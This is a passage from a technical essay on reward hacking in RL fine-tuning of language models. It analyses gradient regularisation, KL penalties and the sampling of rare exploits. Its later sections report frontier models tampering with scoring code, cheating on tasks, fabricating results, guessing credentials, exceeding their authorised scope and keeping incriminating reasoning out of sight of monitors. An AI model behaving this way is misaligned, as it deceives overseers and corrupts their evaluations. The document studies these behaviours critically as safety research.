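The formula is hard to apply to RLHF. For a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a billion parameters, ‖g‖₁ is about 31,600, and at a learning rate of 0.000003 the term comes to about 94 points, which is too large for a first-order correction to be trustworthy. Sampling noise can also change the effect. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, concluded that a high β₂ can compensate for Adam's tendency towards steep regions when batches are small and noisy, but strengthens it when batches are large. Policy gradients are very noisy, so RLHF may belong to the small-batch case. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) argues that Adam does move towards flatter regions, though in a different sense of flatness from that of stochastic gradient descent.

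Theory therefore doesn't settle whether ordinary RLHF training favours flat maxima at all. Ackermann and colleagues use two propositions to address the separate question of whether favouring them would help avoid exploits.

### From flat parameters to an accurate reward model

In this argument, a maximum is flat if moving the parameters by up to ℰ in any direction lowers the average proxy reward by at most L̂. The aim is to show that a policy at such a maximum rarely produces sharp pairs, meaning two responses within a distance δ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than K.

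Proposition 3.3 treats each response as a point in a continuous space. The policy is Gaussian: its parameters determine an average response, and it adds random noise Z with a fixed covariance. The proxy reward has to be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most b per unit of distance. If moving the average response by up to a distance D also lowers the average reward by at most L̂, then the slope of the proxy reward at the average response is at most

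G = L̂/D + b·D/2 + b·E‖Z‖.

A much steeper slope would incur a loss greater than L̂ within the distance D. The other two terms account for curvature and for blurring by the noise. Sharp pairs therefore cannot occur within a radius r = (K/δ − G)/b of the average response, so the policy produces them with probability at most 2·P(‖Z‖ > r).

For example, suppose a one-dimensional response has standard normal noise, with b = 0.1, D = 1, K = 1 and δ = 2. The probability of a sharp pair is then at most 46% if L̂ = 0.25, and at most 1.4% at a flatter maximum where L̂ = 0.1.

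Proposition 3.4 connects sharp pairs to the reward model's errors. It assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that two responses within δ of each other differ by at most L·δ in true quality. If K is larger than L·δ, then

excess loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(L·δ))² · P(sharp pair).

The excess loss is the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses, minus the true reward's loss on the same responses. With K = 2 and L·δ = 0.5, the reward model predicts a preference of at least 88% where the true preference is at most 62%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

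Many sharp pairs prove that a reward model is inaccurate, but a reward model without them can still be inaccurate. Suppose a reward model adds a thousandth of a point for every extra token. Similar responses then get similar scores, but a policy can still gain a full point by adding 1,000 tokens of padding. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether gradient regularisation prevents convergence to flat but incorrect regions.

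The first step also has a gap. It adapts a result from Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which gives only an upper limit on the distance D. D could therefore be close to zero, in which case flatness would guarantee nothing. The gap looks repairable for a single prompt. If, as Ackermann and colleagues assume, the parameters can move the average response in every direction, then to first order D is at least ℰ times the smallest singular value of the matrix that relates parameter changes to response changes. The guarantee remains weak if the parameters can barely move the average response in some directions.

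Lee and Yoon tested the idea on simulated agents, not language models. In one task, the shortest path to the goal led through a narrow gap between two obstacles. An agent trained with ordinary PPO tended to take that path and came dangerously close to the obstacles, but one trained with a variant that seeks flat maxima avoided the gap. This shows how flatness can protect against small errors in an agent's actions, but the obstacles were part of the real task, so the agent had no faulty reward to exploit.

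Language models fit the assumptions badly. They produce discrete tokens, and it is unclear how to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest using the model's internal representations, so that responses with similar meanings are close together. Even then, the true reward in mathematics is not smooth, because changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

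The bound is also very weak for rare exploits, because the factor in front of the probability never exceeds 0.5, however large K is. If one response in 200,000 is an exploit, at most about one pair in 100,000 contains one, so exploits add at most 0.000005 to the guaranteed loss. The earlier heavy-tailed policy had this one-in-200,000 exploitation rate at t = 1,000,000, and its average proxy reward was 10 points above the base policy's.

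### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues looked for the predicted link in a Reddit summarisation task, where an 8B version of Skywork-Reward supplied the gold reward. They trained Pythia 1B using GRPO with a KL penalty. Every 200 steps, they did a reference reset, which replaced the reference model from which the penalty measures distance with the current policy. To estimate sharpness, they applied 32 random perturbations to the parameters and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. They also measured the proxy reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's latest responses, using labels from the gold model.

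After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and the gradient norm jumped. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss fell together. The theory predicts this, but all three could fall for another reason, such as the KL penalty stopping the policy from changing further.

Reference resets improved the final policy in three of four cases. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to reference summaries:

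| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker KL penalty might seem to explain the gains. The best policy after one stage is the base policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Using it as the new reference and optimising again multiplies by the same factor, so after k stages the result is

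π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(k·r/β),

which is also the best policy for a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 should therefore match a single stage at β = 0.06. Pythia 1B's proxy reward was indeed similar under both after 1,200 steps, but its gold reward was much higher with resets. None of the fixed coefficients that Ackermann and colleagues tried, from 0.03 to 0.08, reached the same trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. Lowering the coefficient to β/k in stage k while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much as resetting it.

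So resets change which policy training reaches, as well as how far it goes. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the implicit regularisation that Barrett and Dherin described. As support, they note that longer stages, which give the gradient norm more time to fall, led to a better trade-off. But they used Adam with settings for which the full-batch theory predicts the opposite preference, and at their learning rate the penalty for plain gradient steps is tiny. When they discuss the declining coefficient, they instead suggest that a reset keeps the policy close to a good region found in the previous stage, which could work without any preference for flatness. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to change sharpness without changing the resets.

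The benefit also didn't carry over to their instruction-following experiments on the AlpacaFarm dataset. Compared with a fixed KL penalty, resets raised the win rate by 0.5 points for the 0.5B model but lowered it by 0.5 points for the 1.5B model and by 3.6 points for the 3B model.

### Penalising the gradient explicitly

A more direct test is to add the gradient penalty to the objective. Ackermann and colleagues used a method from *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) that avoids computing second derivatives. Each update first computes the gradient g₁ of the loss on a batch. It then moves the parameters by ε·g₁, which raises the loss slightly, and computes a second gradient g₂ there. Finally, it returns to the original parameters and takes a step against

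g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

For small ε, (g₂ − g₁)/ε is approximately the second-derivative matrix times g₁, which is half the gradient of ‖g₁‖². The update therefore minimises the loss plus (γ/2)·‖g₁‖². In the AlpacaFarm experiments, γ ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, so the explicit penalty was roughly 670 to 67,000 times as strong as the hidden penalty of a plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.000003. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂ alone. This is essentially sharpness-aware minimisation, which Lee and Yoon added to PPO.

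Computing the second gradient adds little time to training. In one set of runs, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and also judged the final win rates. Gradient regularisation without a KL penalty had a higher win rate than the KL penalty at all three model sizes: 18.5% against 16.9% at 0.5B, 29.2% against 27.6% at 1.5B, and 59.2% against 52.8% at 3B. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5B model, including the reward model, to obtain three independent results. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, but with the most accurate of the three reward models, reference resets beat gradient regularisation by 42.4% to 40.2%. The 3B result, which showed the largest advantage over the KL penalty, comes from a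 single run of the pipeline.

The differences were much larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when a small language model judged the answers:

| Test accuracy on GSM8K | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model, judged by a model | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B model, judged by a model | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B model, checked by a rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
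| 1.5B model, checked by a rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

With gradient regularisation, the 0.5B policy did as well with a 1.5B judge as an unregularised policy did with a stronger 4B judge. The comparison with the KL penalty is less conclusive because Ackermann and colleagues tuned neither the KL coefficient nor γ for these experiments.

The unregularised runs are relevant to implicit regularisation because they also used finite gradient steps, and so had whatever preference for flatness ordinary training has. That preference did not stop the 1.5B model from falling from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The experiments are evidence for adding an explicit gradient penalty and against relying on the implicit penalty that finite steps are supposed to provide.

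Ackermann and colleagues also describe a milder failure on MATH, a harder set of problems whose answers are checked by a rule. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000. With regularisation, it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They interpret the drop as exploitation, with the policy concentrating on easy questions. But a policy that gets more hard questions wrong loses proxy reward as well as true reward, so the result seems to show unstable training more than a faulty reward.

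### Is flatness the reason it works?

The most direct support for the proposed mechanism comes from the summarisation task, where Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5B model with strong gradient regularisation. The reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its value at the start of training, which did not happen with a KL penalty or resets. Repetitive responses would also shrink the gradient, but they would raise the loss of a useful reward model, because two identical responses always produce a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), the same as random guessing. However, the response pairs may have become easier to tell apart, which would lower the loss without making the reward model's errors any smaller.

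Computing g₂ exactly requires sampling new responses from the perturbed policy or reweighting the old ones to account for its different probabilities. But Ackermann and colleagues reused the old responses without reweighting, which removes the penalty completely in a softmax table. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the gradient puts each sampled response's advantage on that response's logit, whatever the current probabilities are. Perturbing the parameters doesn't change the gradient, so g₂ equals g₁.

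In a language model the two gradients do differ, because the logits depend on the parameters in complicated ways and because responses that begin differently have different later tokens. But the method still doesn't penalise exactly the quantity in the theory. In a test with Pythia 1B, the shortcut reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, compared with 54.6% for reweighting and 53.0% for new samples. The versions closer to the theory didn't perform better, though each figure comes from a single run and new samples make the gradient noisier.

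The closest independent support comes from image generation. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against a reward model for images. They measured sharpness as the drop in reward when they changed the image slightly in the direction that lowered the reward most. During training, sharpness correlated at −0.80 with the score from one separate reward model and at −0.67 with the score from another. Part of each correlation could reflect the passage of time, if sharpness rises and quality falls as training continues.

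Kim and Sim then trained on a one-step approximation of the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood of each image and of the model's parameters. This raised scores on both separate reward models for all four training methods they tried with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They evaluated the results mainly with other reward models, along with a study of 17 people. Images also suit the theory better than text, because pixels vary continuously and a small change to them hardly affects what people see.

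A more basic problem is that models with identical outputs can differ in parameter sharpness. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both predict exactly x for every input x, but their sharpness differs by a factor of eight. The same can happen in neural networks, where scaling up one layer and scaling down the next often leaves the output unchanged. Whether a policy exploits the reward model depends only on its outputs, so parameter sharpness can't be a reliable measure of exploitation in general. Cattaneo and Shigida describe the evidence on sharpness measures that correct for scale as mixed.

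A commenter on the forum post *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* raised a related doubt, seeing no reason why exploits in general should be more sensitive to parameter changes than other strategies. Exploitation is a category that matters to people, but neither the model nor the reward function distinguishes it from honest success. The commenter suggested measuring how the reward varies around exploiting solutions. The model that fooled its judge with extra brackets and tags may have found a fragile trick, but padding and flattery are broad habits that should survive small parameter changes.

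### A gradient penalty and the rare exploit

A small calculation shows how an exact gradient penalty would treat the policies behind catastrophic Goodhart. As an illustration, let a softmax policy have only two responses, an exploit with probability p and reward t, and an ordinary answer with reward 0. The squared gradient of the average reward is

‖∇J‖² = 2·p²·(1 − p)²·t².

If an exploit adds t points of reward and appears in a fraction p = c/t of responses, it raises the average reward by c. When t is large, the squared gradient is about 2c² and barely depends on t. With c = 5, for example, the squared gradient is about 50 both for an exploit that adds 1,000 points in one of 200 responses and for one that adds a million points in one of 200,000.

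With a penalty of μ·‖∇J‖², the objective is about c − 2·μ·c², which increases until the gain c reaches 1/(4·μ). Since μ is γ/2, the strongest setting on AlpacaFarm (γ = 0.1) would stop exact gradient training at a gain of 5 points. The limit is 500 points at γ = 0.001, and about 330,000 for plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.000003. The penalty limits how much average reward the policy gains from the exploit, but not how severe the exploit is. As the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gradient penalty stays the same, so neither penalty rules out such policies.

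The limit also holds only while the exploit is rare. For t = 1,000 and μ = 0.05, the penalty opposes the exploit until it makes up about 49% of responses. Beyond that point, the objective rises as the exploit becomes more common, until it makes up 100% of responses and the gradient is zero. Exact gradient training would never cross that point, but sampled training could, since sampling the earlier exploit twice raised it to about 86% of responses.

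If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the penalty in this model is at most 0.00625 points at μ = 0.05, and it is the same for a correct answer and an exploit that have the same score. The benefits on GSM8K must therefore come from something that a model with one prompt and two responses can't represent, such as the way an exploit spreads through shared parameters.

A policy that always exploits a bounded reward is in a flat region of the reward landscape. Ackermann and colleagues write that they know of no proxy reward with flat but incorrect maxima, but the small GRPO runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* seem to come close. By the end of those runs, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, very few of which were correct. The rewards hardly varied by then, and Razin and colleagues' theorem implies that the gradient is small in such cases. Gradient regularisation would therefore do little to move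 the policy away from the exploit.

### The gradient norm as a warning sign

The gradient norm would be a useful warning sign if it revealed exploitation, because developers can log it without true-reward data. When Ackermann and colleagues trained the 0.5B model on GSM8K with a language model as judge and no regularisation, the gradient norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge and true accuracy fell.

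The gradient norm can also rise without exploitation. In the runs with reference resets, it jumped after every reset, when the policy was learning quickly, and those runs ended with better policies. The norm falls when a policy settles into giving the same kind of response every time, honest or not, so a low norm does not mean that the policy is safe. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the norm could be misleading if the proxy reward has flat but incorrect maxima.

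Response length can also distort the gradient norm. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) treats a small gradient norm as a sign of a good response and rewards the policy for it. The norm tends to be inversely proportional to the square root of the response's length, even when quality doesn't improve, so the method has to correct for length to avoid rewarding padding. Under that scaling, the doubling of response length in the earlier Qwen3-8B experiment would lower the norm by about 29%. The norm in an RLHF log may behave the same way, depending on how the training code averages over tokens. If it does, padding would make the warning signal look better.

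The gradient's direction may carry more information than its length. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, computed the gradient that would make each response more likely, compressed it and scaled it to length 1, which discards its original length. They sorted the results into two clusters and labelled each cluster by having a strong language model inspect 16 examples from it. In programming tasks whose prompts leaked the answer, this method identified exploiting responses with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of around 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning.

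On mathematics problems, the method detected exploits from the earliest checkpoints, before they became dominant at around step 20. The method became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size. Unlike a plot of the gradient norm, it requires someone to recognise at least a few exploits, and its gradients describe individual responses, not the sharpness of the maximum that training is approaching.

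## Does the protection last with stronger models and longer training?

Most of the language-model experiments so far used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and many runs lasted only a few hundred updates. Frontier developers train larger models for longer, often on tasks in which the model runs code and edits files. If training avoids an exploit only because the exploit is rare or slow to learn, a more capable model trained for longer could still learn it.

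### Larger networks in simulated environments

Before language models dominated the subject, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how capability affects exploitation. The researchers trained small neural networks in four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards with known flaws. Four gave the right goals the wrong weights, four replaced a goal with a related quantity, and one measured a goal in only part of the environment. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

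Five of the nine proxies led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In one traffic task, for example, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether. Average speed rose because the cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting to join, but the average commute also rose because the waiting cars were stuck. A developer who saw only the smaller networks' results would have had no warning of this.

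In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training with one proxy raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Larger networks sometimes helped. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, they flew better and scored more points in the actual game.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect exploiting policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a smaller policy that people had approved. This test is relevant to the KL penalty, and it used a symmetric relative of KL divergence. In one traffic task, a bad policy was further from the approved policy than an acceptable one was 89% of the time. The figure was only 53% in the merging task and 45% in the pandemic task, which is about chance. These figures are rough because each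 task had only 10 to 23 policies.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger language model's true reward peaked at about the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. This may be because their language models had already learned to write before reinforcement learning began, whereas Pan and colleagues' networks were trained from scratch, so size may have determined which strategies those networks could learn. The results from simulated agents show that abrupt changes can happen, but they are a poor basis for predicting when a language model will start to exploit its reward.

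### Exploitation by frontier models

METR independently evaluates frontier models on software and AI-research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, tampered with the scoring code on some of these tasks or looked up the answer that the scorer would compare with its own. It did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench, including every run of one RE-Bench task. Possible reasons for the difference are that the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring function and may have been harder.

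Misunderstanding the user's intention doesn't explain most of these exploits. After o3 planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched that intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, an instruction not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 still planned an exploit in most of the 20 runs.

One exploit made a program appear to run almost infinitely fast on a task that measured speed. In training, a reward based on speed could produce the rare, enormous scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires. METR found many of its RE-Bench examples by looking for implausibly high scores, as the outlier argument suggests, but it found far more by reading every run of the affected tasks, because many attempts had failed. A filter on high scores would keep successful exploits out of the training updates, but developers who relied on it would underestimate how often the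 model attempts them.

A year later, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR therefore could not measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people if the model completes it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if exploits counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding the runs with exploits gave 71 hours but left no data for several of the long tasks, so every run on those tasks must have included an attempt to cheat. This fits the earlier argument that exploits take a larger share where honest success is rare, although METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks also affect the rate. In its system card, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks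 and fabricating research results".

These evaluations don't reward the model, so METR can only infer that it learned the behaviour in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives more direct evidence. During reinforcement learning, some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related exploits then appeared in held-out environments. Anthropic audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from later runs.

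So ordinary gradient training did not prevent exploitation at two leading developers, even with any explicit penalties those runs may have included. We don't know how much more or less exploitation a different optimiser would have produced. Finding out would require two runs with different optimisers but the same model, data and rewards, and comparisons between released models can't substitute for them.

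The cases also provide little evidence about the rarest and most extreme exploits. Many HCAST scores are pass or fail, and o3 tried its exploits often enough for them to show up in ordinary testing. Slow growth from a tiny initial probability could still be preventing other exploits that nobody has seen.

### Are newer models worse?

Several developers report that each generation of models exploits rewards less than the last, which is the opposite of what we would expect if capability alone determined exploitation. The table gives figures for Anthropic's models, from a summary of one of its system cards titled *Reward Hacking*. It also includes results from an OpenAI test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when a task is hard or impossible.

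| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
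| Exceeding the authorised scope | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, despite the environments that rewarded credential guessing.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found the reverse trend on programming benchmarks when it compared scores under the standard test set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.2% of problems under the standard set-up and 82.0% under the stricter one. Cursor concluded that exploitation is far more common in newer models, but GPT models did not show the same increase. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap between the two scores on one of the benchmarks.

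The improvements are therefore real on some tests but far from all, and they seem to come from deliberate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits changes ranging from the pre-training data to how responses are graded during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the decline could come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

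### Why developers drop the KL penalty

While models became more capable, many training recipes also dropped the explicit penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removed it. DAPO also loosened the clipping on increases in probability from the usual 20% per batch to 28%. An exploit that depends on one unlikely token could then go from one in a million responses to half of them in 54 batches instead of 72, if every batch contained it.

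Researchers may drop the penalty for reasons unrelated to exploitation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics, left it out because the reference model did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. It also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that accidentally limits the effect of very large rewards. Such rewards are not much of a concern there because the reward is an accuracy score multiplied by a format score.

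Other recent recipes keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) keeps a penalty towards a fixed reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a penalty for stability, measured from the policy that generated the current batch. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task. Like PPO's clipping, a penalty measured from the policy that generated the current batch does not limit how far the policy eventually moves.

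When a program can verify the reward, there is less reason to penalise a policy for moving away from the reference model. Unlike a learned reward model, a rule that compares a final answer with the known one works just as well on unfamiliar text. Long reasoning also increases the penalty, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 2 nats for a response of 200 tokens and 200 nats for one of 20,000. With β = 0.04, the penalties are 0.08 and 8, while a correct answer may earn a reward of only 1.

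A penalty strong enough to suppress rare exploits would also suppress rare legitimate solutions. Suppose a response with an initial probability of one in a million is the only way to earn a reward of 1, and everything else scores 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives that response about 2% of the time. At β = 0.04, it gives it almost always. These figures are the same whether the response is an exploit or the first correct proof the model has found. If developers want the model to learn things that the base policy almost never does, the stronger penalty would largely prevent that learning, while the weaker one would provide little protection against exploits.

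But a verifiable reward is only as reliable as its checker. If the model can overwrite a test file, the reward is flawed however far the policy is from the base policy, and dropping the penalty doesn't fix this.

### More samples, more knowledge and broader habits

Longer training weakens the sampling barrier most directly. If an exploit's initial probability doesn't change before it first appears, the chance of sampling it at least once is as follows:

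| Responses sampled in training | Exploit at one in a million | Exploit at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 23% | 0.03% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 1% |
| 1 billion | practically certain | 63% |

Larger batches and competition from honest answers still offer some protection, but a run thousands of times longer is far more likely to include exploits that never appeared in a small experiment.

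The base policy may also start with a higher probability of exploiting the reward model. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to exploit rewards, without demonstrating it, can make the model do so more or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers present this work as preliminary, but it gives developers a reason to care about what the pre-training text contains. If such text raised an exploit's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the chance of it appearing at least once in a batch of 256 samples would rise from 0.03% to 2.5%.

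Capability also matters, because a model gets no reward from an exploit it can't carry out. Many of o3's attempts failed, and the small models in Wu and Tang's experiment at first rewrote the tests, but their programs still failed them. A stronger model making the same attempts would succeed more often, and training would then reinforce them.

Generalisation could bypass the sampling barrier. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could produce an exploit in a new environment without having sampled it in training. The commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* considered a similar route and thought it speculative. The credential guessing that Anthropic observed is a much milder case, since the exploits in the held-out environments were related to those rewarded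 in training. But it shows that an exploit can spread beyond the environments with faulty rewards.

Scale also makes honest solutions more likely. If a stronger base policy solves a task honestly a hundred times more often but exploits it no more often, exploits make up a much smaller share of what training reinforces. This advantage may not last, because the model learns nothing more from tasks it always solves, so developers move to harder tasks, where honest success is rare again and a checker is harder to write.

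Stronger models may then exploit their rewards more mainly if the checkers improve more slowly than the tasks get harder. METR recommends repairing the scoring function when a monitor finds an exploit, rather than punishing the model. Punishment lowers the reward only for exploits the monitor recognises, so training can shift towards subtler ones, and a more capable model can find more of those.
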